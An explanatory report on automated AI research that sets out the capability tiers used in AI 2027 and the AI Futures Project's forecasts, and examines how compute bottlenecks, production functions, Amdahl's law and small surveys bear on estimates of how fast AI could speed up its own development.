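# Automated AI Research and How Far It Could Rise Above Human Level

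## What automated AI research is and how its capability tiers are defined

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that improves AI systems. It ranges from a coding assistant that drafts a few lines for a programmer to a company, so far hypothetical, in which AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and train their own successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, includes any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, and reserves "full automation" for the case in which AI systems drive the entire process. AI companies are already somewhere within this range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, copied short snippets from chatbots for the next two years, and then began to leave entire files to coding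 agents.

The idea that automated AI research could speed itself up is much older. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1964 that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could also design better machines than people can. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its present form in April 2025. It lays out a scenario, with specific dates, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within the year.

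*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical companion by two members of that team, divides AI capability at and above human level into tiers. Most later forecasts use those tiers or revisions of them, so a forecast for "superintelligence" can't be clearer than the definition it uses.

### The research loop

Most AI research is experimental. A researcher has an idea, for example that a language model would learn arithmetic from less text if it saw the easy examples first. Someone writes code to train one small model this way and another the usual way. The code runs on specialised chips for hours or days. The researcher then reads the results, decides whether any difference is real or due to a bug or chance, and picks the next thing to try.

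Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a month of this work at a leading company. Most of the computing power goes to one large training run for the company's next model, and the research teams share the rest. Each team launches about one small training run a week, and between those runs its members do still smaller ones to find bugs. Ideas that work in these tests move on to larger ones, and the best are used in the large run. Writing the code for a single experiment is itself a smaller loop of drafting, running and fixing.

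AI research requires two skills, implementation and selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means thinking of experiments, ranking them and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Researchers call skill at selection "research taste". A researcher with good taste gets more value from each experiment and so needs fewer to reach the same improvement.

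Job titles at AI companies divide the work in roughly the same way. According to Toner and colleagues, research engineers write the experiment code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets, while research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which projects get computing power. The division is not clean. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat all interpretation of results as a matter of taste, whereas Toner and colleagues assign scientists the interpretation of unexpected results and consider general analysis closer to engineering.

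Coding is easier to automate than choosing experiments, because there is a great deal of code to train on and a test suite shows within minutes whether a program works. It may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, and even then nobody knows what the experiments not run would have found. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expected AI systems to master coding first, with human scientists directing large teams of AI coders for some time before AI systems took over the choice of experiments too.

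### Computing power, software and three measures of speed

An AI company can make its models more capable by training them with more computing power or by improving its software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn computing power into capability. Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its computing power and also improves its software so that the same result takes half as much computing power, its effective compute quadruples.

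This debate focuses mostly on software because software improvements feed back into AI development faster. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first. So people use the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating progress that AI drives by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Computing power would still matter, because experiments use it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) says that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is no use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

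It follows that "AI makes research five times faster" can mean three quite different things.

- **Labour uplift** is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, without AI, to match the labour done with AI.
- **Software uplift** is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it.
- **The pace of progress** is the speed at which model capability rises overall, from software and computing power together.

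Kokotajlo and Lifland called software uplift the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and defined it as how many times longer the same software progress would take without AI help. If a company would need five weeks without AI help to make the progress it now makes in one, the multiplier is 5. Without AI help, the company may still experiment on AI models and use them in fixed roles such as generating training text, but it may not use them to think of, rank or code experiments. In both cases, the company may add no more than a trivial amount of computing power, so the comparison isolates software.

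Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the speed-ups in overall progress, software and labour can differ. If AI doubles a company's pace of progress while its computing power grows as before, software must supply all of the extra speed. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it must advance three times as fast, since one half plus three halves makes two. If it normally accounts for two thirds, two and a half times is enough. Cotra's rough estimate of the software uplift is about 2.5 to 3. The labour uplift must be larger because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Cotra roughly estimates it at 4 to 9 at the start and perhaps 10 after some months, once the easier discoveries have been made. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 for the labour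 speed-up that would double overall progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but software progress only 5 times faster.

Cotra pictures a labour uplift of ten as a researcher in a time warp, who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Labour uplift is also easy to misread as a number of extra staff, but ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one person, because they have to divide the work and coordinate. In surveys, respondents may have in mind either how fast they finish tasks or how much the finished work is worth. A programmer who builds ten quick prototypes that nobody needed has gained a lot of speed but little value. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore asked about speed and value separately.

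### The four tiers of April 2025

The lowest tier in *Takeoff Forecast* is the superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding work of AI research. A system qualifies if a company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using no more than 5% of its computing power. Each agent must also be as skilled as the company's best coder and finish coding tasks 30 times faster on average.

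Several details of the definition affect what qualifies. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so an AI that writes 30 times faster but makes many false starts does not pass. Time spent waiting for an experiment to run does not count against the AI. One "agent" may consist of several copies of a model working together. The agents must also match other top coders whose specialities differ from the best coder's. The number of human researchers is the number the company would have employed if AI had displaced none of them, because otherwise a company could reach the milestone by dismissing staff.

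The superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, extends the same factors of 30 from coding to the whole job of a researcher. It has to match the best human researcher in research taste as well as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected for their scenario that a leading company in 2027 would own the equivalent of ten million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They calculated that the company could use 5% of that computing power to run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, equal to about 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed.

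The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is the tier above the SAR. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the best human researcher at the company is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. It keeps the SAR's 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the highest tier, extends the same doubled lead to every cognitive task, but the median is taken from the whole profession instead of one company's staff.

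### The revisions

In December 2025 the same group rebuilt its forecasting model and changed most of the definitions (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The largest change was to drop the factors of 30 from the research tiers. A SAR now only has to match a staff of human researchers who are all as good as the best one, working at ordinary speed and in ordinary numbers. The group also began to track coding and research taste separately, and replaced the superhuman coder with the less demanding automated coder as its main coding milestone. It added a general tier below ASI, called top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and renamed the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

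| Tier | Test since December 2025 | Limit on resources |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Alone, it gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's computing power |
| SAR | Research taste equal to that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher; must also be an automated coder | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |
| SIAR | Lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median, in standard deviations; must also be an automated coder | As for a SAR |
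| TED-AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare; any tenth of those jobs at one time on half of US AI computing power |
| ASI | Lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, across the same 95% of remote jobs | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

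The budget for taste is smaller than the budget for coding because companies now spend more human labour on code than on choosing experiments.

During 2026, the group restated the milestones as choices a company might face. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the SAR. A company has one roughly when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The November update also describes TED-AI more simply, as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

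The new wording of the SAR differs slightly from the table. It compares AI with the best researchers in the world, while the December test used the best at one company. Both versions compare AI alone with humans alone, so neither tests whether humans still add anything to a team that has AI. Suppose a company's AI systems do ten units of research by themselves, its human researchers do one, and the two together do thirteen. The company would pass the test easily, but it would still lose almost a quarter of its output without the humans. The AI Futures Project describes the SAR as the point at which human researchers become obsolete, which is a stronger condition than the one it tests for.

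Comparing forecasts from before and after December 2025 therefore takes some care. Under the old definition, a SAR is an enormous, extremely fast workforce, but under the new one it might barely outperform a very good human staff.

### The SIAR in numbers

A SIAR must be twice as far above a company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Suppose the best researcher is worth three median researchers. A SIAR is then worth 3 × 3 = 9 of the best researcher, or 27 median ones.

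In general, if the best researcher is worth *k* median researchers, the lead of the best over the median is log *k*. The lead of a SIAR over the best is 2 × log *k*, which equals log *k*². A SIAR is then worth *k*² of the best researcher and *k*³ of the median. Because the spread between humans enters as a square, small differences in the estimate of that spread make large differences to the tier:

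| Best researcher, in median researchers | SIAR, in best researchers | SIAR, in median researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 36 | 216 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland put a SIAR at about ten times the best human, based on a spread of 3.25 in research taste from a small survey. The tenfold figure is the value of the AI's labour before any bottleneck from computing power, and in their version it excludes the gains from extra speed and extra copies.

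A logarithmic scale sets a much higher bar for a SIAR than an ordinary scale would. On an ordinary scale, the best researcher, worth 3, leads the median, worth 1, by 2. Twice that lead is 4, which would put a SIAR at 7 median researchers, or little more than twice the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred logarithms because they think ability among researchers follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve and a few people stand far above the rest. Their wording is slightly inconsistent, since they also describe the SIAR's lead as "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's lead over the median. Read literally, that would make the SIAR's lead a factor of 12 in this example (3 × 4) instead of 9. The two readings agree only when the best researcher is worth exactly four median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own calculation squares the spread, as in the table.

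The December 2025 version replaces the multiples with standard deviations, the usual unit of distance on a bell curve. An AI's level is its percentile among an unlimited number of hypothetical researchers drawn from the same process that filled the company's posts, converted into standard deviations above the median. The two definitions agree if ability is lognormally distributed and differ otherwise.

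At a company with 1,000 researchers, the best is about one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A SIAR has to exceed that researcher by twice this gap, which puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If a million parallel Earths each had a version of this company, they would employ a billion researchers in total, and the best of them would be about 6 standard deviations above the median, roughly halfway from the real company's best researcher to the SIAR. About one person in 10²⁰ would reach 9.3, and 10²⁰ is many times the number of people who have ever lived.

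### What the definitions assume

Research ability consists of several skills, but the discussion above treats it as a single quantity, which can obscure which skills an AI has. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the first superhuman coder to have research taste at only the 25th percentile of a leading company's staff, but they judged that its labour would still be worth more than a median researcher's because its engineering would make up for its poor taste. Such an AI could have the same score as a thoughtful human who codes slowly, yet be useful for quite different things. Coding and taste have been tracked separately since December 2025, which removes part of the problem. But taste is also a mixture of skills, since a researcher may be good at spotting flawed results and bad at thinking of anything new.

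"Twice the gap" also has to mean something above the human range, where there are no humans to measure. For research taste, an AI that reaches a given improvement with a ninth of the experiments the best human would need is nine times as good in a sense that a company could check, at least afterwards. This measure fails for results that no human would have reached at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the top engines. No number of players at Carlsen's level would equal such an engine, so the ratio between them has no finite value. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation never could have made, which would make the progress multiplier infinite, and they write that they are not sure how to handle this.

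The standard-deviation version has a different weakness in the same range. It always gives a number, but beyond about 3 standard deviations that number is based on the tail of an assumed curve, not on observed researchers. If human research ability has a limit, an AI above that limit would have no percentile.

The bar for a SIAR also depends on which humans it is compared with. The definition uses the staff of an AI company, who are already heavily selected. If a company hires only stars, its best researcher is not far above its median, so a SIAR doesn't have to exceed that best researcher by as much. Company size matters too. If the company of 1,000 in the example above grew to 10,000 people with the same distribution of talent, its best researcher would be worth about 3.8 median ones instead of 3, and a SIAR would have to be worth 14 of the best instead of 9. Using AI researchers worldwide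 as the comparison group raises the bar much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Measured from that worldwide median, the best researcher in the 1,000-person company would be worth at least 9 median researchers, and a SIAR would have to be worth at least 81 of the best.

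For ASI, the difficulty applies to every profession. Occupations range from a few hundred members to millions, and their training from a week to a decade, so the distance from median to best differs as well. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project addressed this by defining the "median professional" as the hypothetical median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, if all of them had trained professionally for the task. This definition sets the same standard for every task, but nobody can observe that standard.

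### Why an AI may not reach the tiers in order

The definitions only partly determine the order of the tiers. A SAR must also be an automated coder, a SIAR must be better than a SAR, and an ASI must exceed a TED-AI. They put few constraints on how the research tiers are ordered relative to the general ones. An AI could far surpass the best human researchers and still be mediocre at law or logistics, and an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs might still be unable to automate AI research. Under the April 2025 definitions, a superhuman coder could not arrive later than a SAR, because both had to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than humans. The revised definition of a SAR drops those requirements, so a company could now have a SAR before it has a superhuman coder.

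Tiers may also arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR. They cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, as a reason to distrust guesses about which skill will come last. They gave a 55% chance that the coder would lack some research skills that new training environments could teach, and a 30% chance of a deeper obstacle that would take new science to overcome. That obstacle might be learning from very little data, which research scientists have to do but research engineers perhaps do not.

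By 2026 there was some mixed evidence on how uneven the skills are. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast update, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on the test's tasks. None of the forecasters thought an automated coder existed yet, so by this measure taste had reached expert level before coding was fully automated, the reverse of what the 2025 ladder suggests. However, the tasks had answers that the testers could verify, and many of a research leader's decisions have no such answer.

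Others see taste as the skill that lags. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language-model research, accepts that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years, but expects good ideas to become scarce (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). Tests of longer, less defined projects fit that view better. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that frontier agents still struggle with such work, though its researchers call the result tentative and plan to repeat the tests with newer models and a larger sample. The two sets of results are compatible if an AI can choose well between experiments that someone has laid out for it, but chooses badly when it has to set a project's direction over months.

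People also disagree about how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields, and the answer determines whether the research tiers or the general tiers come first. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on found it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field, or to get stuck where progress depends on slow trial and error in the physical world. If the second group is right, a company could have a SIAR working on its own software for some time while TED-AI was still out of reach, even though TED-AI is a lower bar in every respect except breadth.

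## How extra research labour turns into progress when experiments need computing power

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR), as Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it in April 2025, supplies 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour of a company's human research staff. They forecast a software uplift of only 25, mostly because research also needs experiment compute, the computing power that a company uses to test research ideas.

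Suppose a team needs two days to code an experiment, which then runs for three days. If AI cuts the coding time to almost nothing, the cycle falls from five days to about three. More coders can't shorten it further. They can prepare other experiments, but if the company's chips are already busy, those experiments wait in a queue. Extra labour then speeds up progress only if it gets more out of each hour of computing, for example by picking better experiments or stopping failed ones early.

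### A simple production function

Economists call a formula that relates inputs to output a production function. Writing for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposes one in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so ten times the labour and ten times the compute give ten times the progress. If compute stays fixed, 30 times the labour gives about 6.5 times the progress (30^0.55), and 1,000 times the labour would give about 45 times the progress.

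"Labour" here means labour uplift, not headcount, so a thousandfold increase in staff would give less than 45. The formula also describes progress at a single moment and leaves out that discoveries tend to get harder. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so the figure for a thousandfold increase is an extrapolation.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. With 30 times as much labour, progress would be 11 times as fast in the first case and 2.8 times as fast in the second. The choice matters even for modest speed-ups. If software supplies two thirds of AI progress, doubling the overall pace takes 5.3 times as much labour with Greenblatt's preferred exponents, 3.7 times with a labour exponent of 0.7, and 21 times with 0.3.

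Holding computing power fixed isolates the effect of labour, but a real company would probably increase it. Tadepalli points out that a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power when its researchers speed up. In Greenblatt's formula, an additional chip adds 6.5 times as much progress after labour has grown 30-fold as it did before.

### When computing power becomes a hard limit

With Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can produce any speed at all, even on a single chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that models of this kind may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. The usual alternative is a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, gives both inputs equal weight:

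progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes one like Greenblatt's, with both exponents at 0.5. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and progress approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. The table gives the speed of software progress on fixed compute, as a multiple of today's.

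| ρ | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first four rows differ by less than a factor of two with 30 times the labour, but by a factor of almost 180 with a million times. A modest speed-up is therefore little evidence of where the ceiling is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic, where capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. However, a doubling is compatible with every row except perhaps the last.

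Critics of a software intelligence explosion take their values of ρ from other industries. The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, and argued that such a tight limit would end any acceleration before software became ten times more efficient. At that value, an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would speed up software progress to less than six times today's pace.

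Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, so applying their estimates to a millionfold change is a huge extrapolation. The data also show what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Human firms take years or decades to do this, but fast AI workers might need only days or weeks.

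Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher. It argues in part that a ceiling below 10 times seems implausible, given how much abundant labour could do to save compute. This judgement is informed, but it comes from conversations with AI researchers and the same kind of small surveys that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, so it adds little independent evidence.

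Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how far computing power and researchers can replace each other at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by shifting their spending towards compute, the two inputs can replace each other; otherwise, each needs the other.

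Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they counted all research compute alike, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labour can readily replace compute, so limited compute does not cap what extra labour can achieve. When they instead counted only the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

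Both estimates have a serious weakness, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs in their second estimate, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Better data would have to come from the companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour as one of the biggest unknowns.

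The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments are enough. As software becomes more efficient, a company can run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so computing power limits its research less. It can't run more experiments near the size of its largest model, because better software doesn't change how many of those fit on its chips. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell substantially over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and that algorithms kept improving anyway.

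That reply is less convincing if the improvements depended on scale. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of changes that help more as training compute grows. Small experiments would understate the value of such changes. Past progress would then have relied on growing compute, and would be a poor guide to what extra labour can do without that growth.

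### How a superhuman coder would speed up research fivefold

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from their superhuman coder without using a production function. They listed the ways nearly free coding could help a company, guessed a speed-up for each and multiplied the guesses.

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Guessed speed-up |
|---|---|
| The company can move its compute to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
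| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fewer experiments waste compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest gain comes from moving compute to the most important work. Suppose a company's most important team has 20% of the compute. If the company gave that team all of it today, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team's members wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended, so the team could work about five times as fast. The AI coders would also reduce waste by checking every experiment for bugs, watching it overnight and stopping it once the result was clear.

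The product is 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10), which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5. They note that the list leaves out any help the coder gives with choosing experiments, and that including it would raise the figure. The list might also leave out bottlenecks, such as the time people need to think and plan.

Almost all of the estimated gain comes from better use of compute rather than from hours saved on coding. In Greenblatt's formula, a software uplift of 5 on fixed compute requires a labour uplift of about 19. To achieve this, a superhuman coder would have to help as much as making the whole research staff, including the people who choose the experiments, about 19 times faster.

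### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland first extended the same list with further gains from moving compute, catching errors and shrinking experiments. They also added a factor of 2 to 8 for the amount of thought behind each research decision and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for the quality of that thought, and they increased the penalty for shared blind spots. Multiplying these guesses by the coder's factor of 5 gave 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900.

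They rejected this result because it "feels too high". They put more trust in two methods based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24, and settled on 25. The surveys were small and mostly informal:

| Question | Respondents | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast would your research go with ten times the compute? | 185 in a Twitter poll | 1.2 to 2 times as fast, towards the high end |
| The same question | 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | 1.18 times as fast |
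| How fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | The same 6 | 0.6 times as fast |
| How much faster would research go if everyone at your company were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median? | 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 6.25 times |
| How fast would AI progress be with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times faster? | 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies | About 5 times as fast |

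The calculation that gave 26 starts with human researchers who work 30 times faster. The company's chips don't speed up, so the researchers have a thirtieth of the usual compute for each day of work they experience. The Slack poll had estimated that a tenfold cut in compute would leave 60% of normal progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research needs more compute than the respondents' own work, and estimated that a thirtyfold cut would leave 22%. Working 30 times faster at 22% of normal progress gives about 7 times the normal rate of progress.

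They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, who could design experiments more carefully, watch them as they run, and pursue theory that needs little compute. They multiplied by another 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. The survey answer was 6.25, but a real staff is already better than one made up entirely of median researchers, so they used the square root. Finally, they cut the result roughly in half because copies of one AI would be less diverse than a human staff. The 90% interval runs from 8 to 139.

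The factor of 7 depends heavily on an adjustment to the result of a poll of six people. With the unadjusted 0.6, the same kind of extrapolation leaves about 47% of progress after a thirtyfold cut, and the first step gives 14 instead of 7. The factor of 7 is close to the 6.5 from Greenblatt's formula, but this is weak confirmation because Redwood Research describes that formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's own model.

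The Slack respondents also expected less benefit from extra compute than Greenblatt's formula implies. If a tenth of the compute cuts progress to 0.6 times its original rate, the formula implies that ten times the compute should raise it to about 1.7 times that rate, but the respondents said 1.18. They expected a cut in compute to affect progress more than an equivalent increase, as in a CES function with negative ρ. Six answers are far too few to settle the matter, and respondents to the larger Twitter poll leaned towards a bigger benefit.

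The estimate of 24 starts from the answer of 5 in the last row of the table, which comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that answer because the question covered all AI progress, and about half of that comes from growing training compute. They then applied the same factor of 2.5 for having only the best researchers.

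The agreement between 26 and 24 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Both estimates include the same 2.5 from eight people. Only the 26 includes a penalty for lost diversity, although a SAR workforce would consist mostly of copies in either case. Applying the penalty to both gives 26 and 12, and leaving it out of both gives about 52 and 24.

Apart from its size, 417 was worth dropping because multiplying separate guesses can exaggerate the total speed-up. Forethought also asked its interviewees about separate sources of speed-up, and Kokotajlo and Lifland found that those answers multiplied to about 14, almost three times the 5 that the same people gave when asked directly. Some of the gains probably overlap. For instance, if a company already stops bad experiments early, it saves less by making them smaller. The superhuman coder's estimated speed-up of 5 also comes from multiplying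 separate guesses, and no survey checked it. If the method exaggerated that figure to the same degree, the coder's uplift would be closer to 2.

### What researchers expected to run short

In its March 2024 interviews, Forethought asked interviewees to imagine that their company's compute kept growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run all the AI copies. They first considered a large project of their own, then the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from about 2 to 20 times the current one, and they stressed their uncertainty.

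Most of them said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not produce an enormous speed-up. Another could think of many things to improve, including model architecture and the selection of training data, but said each would still need compute to test. Data from the physical world was a further constraint, because robots, protein research and control systems for fusion reactors all need real measurements, which are slow to collect however fast the researchers think.

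They expected small experiments to benefit most, since writing the code is often most of the work. But small experiments can mislead. One interviewee noted that training on human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on small models might have abandoned it.

The interviewees disagreed about how much better experiments could become. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that random noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers might gain a lot by running more of that kind. The interviewees also described useful work that needs little compute, such as better prompts, better software around existing models, and specialised versions of a model. One suggested having the AI copies write high-quality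 training data for their successors.

Forethought found the five through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their typical answer was that 900 times the labour would speed up progress by a factor of only about 5, even though such people might be expected to overestimate the speed-up.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup of a process when only some of its steps get faster. If a step that takes 10% of the total time can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if everything else takes no time. More generally, if steps that take a share *p* of the total time become *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster.

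Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would speed up coding a hundredfold. By Amdahl's law, this alone would make research five times faster only if coding took up 81% of research time, which is implausible when experiments run for days. Their estimate of a fivefold speed-up therefore depends on the other gains they list, such as smaller experiments and less waste.

Steve Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that this problem is even worse for the higher multipliers. Besides running experiments, people building a model collect data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Newman imagines 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times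 faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's highest multiplier, 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, requires that no more than 0.05% of the work stay at human speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, and they answer that progress depends on the value of experiments as well as their number. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI speeds up only the choosing. By Amdahl's law, the company can run at most twice as many experiments. But if the AI chooses experiments that are each worth three times as much, progress can be up to six times as fast. Even if no step took less time, progress would still be three times as fast.

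This reply is correct, but better choices don't make up for every kind of bottleneck. Newman gives the example of tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. If a company can't tell whether its model's answers to such tasks are good, it will struggle to improve them however well it chooses its other experiments. The reply also can't support the figure of 5 for the superhuman coder, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that system to have worse research taste than most of the company's staff.

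Greenblatt raised a different objection in the comments on Newman's article. Because a SAR does the whole job 30 times faster than humans, even the slowest 1% of the work in the example with 200 activities would speed up 30 times, which raises the cap from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that the argument rested mostly on a misunderstanding of the tiers. They still disagreed about how long it would take to build an AI with no weak spots, and Greenblatt added that compute could remain a serious bottleneck.

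However, Greenblatt's answer depends on the April 2025 definition of a SAR. Since December 2025, the definition has not required a SAR to work faster than humans, so a company could have one while some steps still ran at human speed. Amdahl's law would then apply again.

The cap may also rise over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are all necessary. Only humans can do some of them, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Under Amdahl's law, if that share fell from 1% to 0.1%, the cap would rise from 100 to 1,000. The model deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so it covers the limit set by work that AI can't yet do, but not the limit set by a shortage of chips.

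*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, provides some evidence on whether extra thought can make up for scarce compute. It compared Claude Opus 5 working normally with a version that had to keep thinking between experiments and could pause only after producing 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or once the current experiment had finished. The second version often predicted results, set conditions for stopping an experiment and searched the literature more widely, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected plentiful AI labour to do.

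The extra thought made the AI's use of compute 1.38 times as efficient and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thought could have doubled efficiency or not improved it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a factor of 3 from 30 times as many workers, a much larger increase in labour than in the test. The test also used the same model in both versions, so it measured the value of thinking longer, not better judgement.

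## How much better research judgement is worth

Once AI has automated coding and a company's experiments are limited by computing power, its progress depends mostly on how much it learns from each experiment. The AI Futures Project therefore expects better research judgement, rather than better coding, to drive most of any software intelligence explosion.

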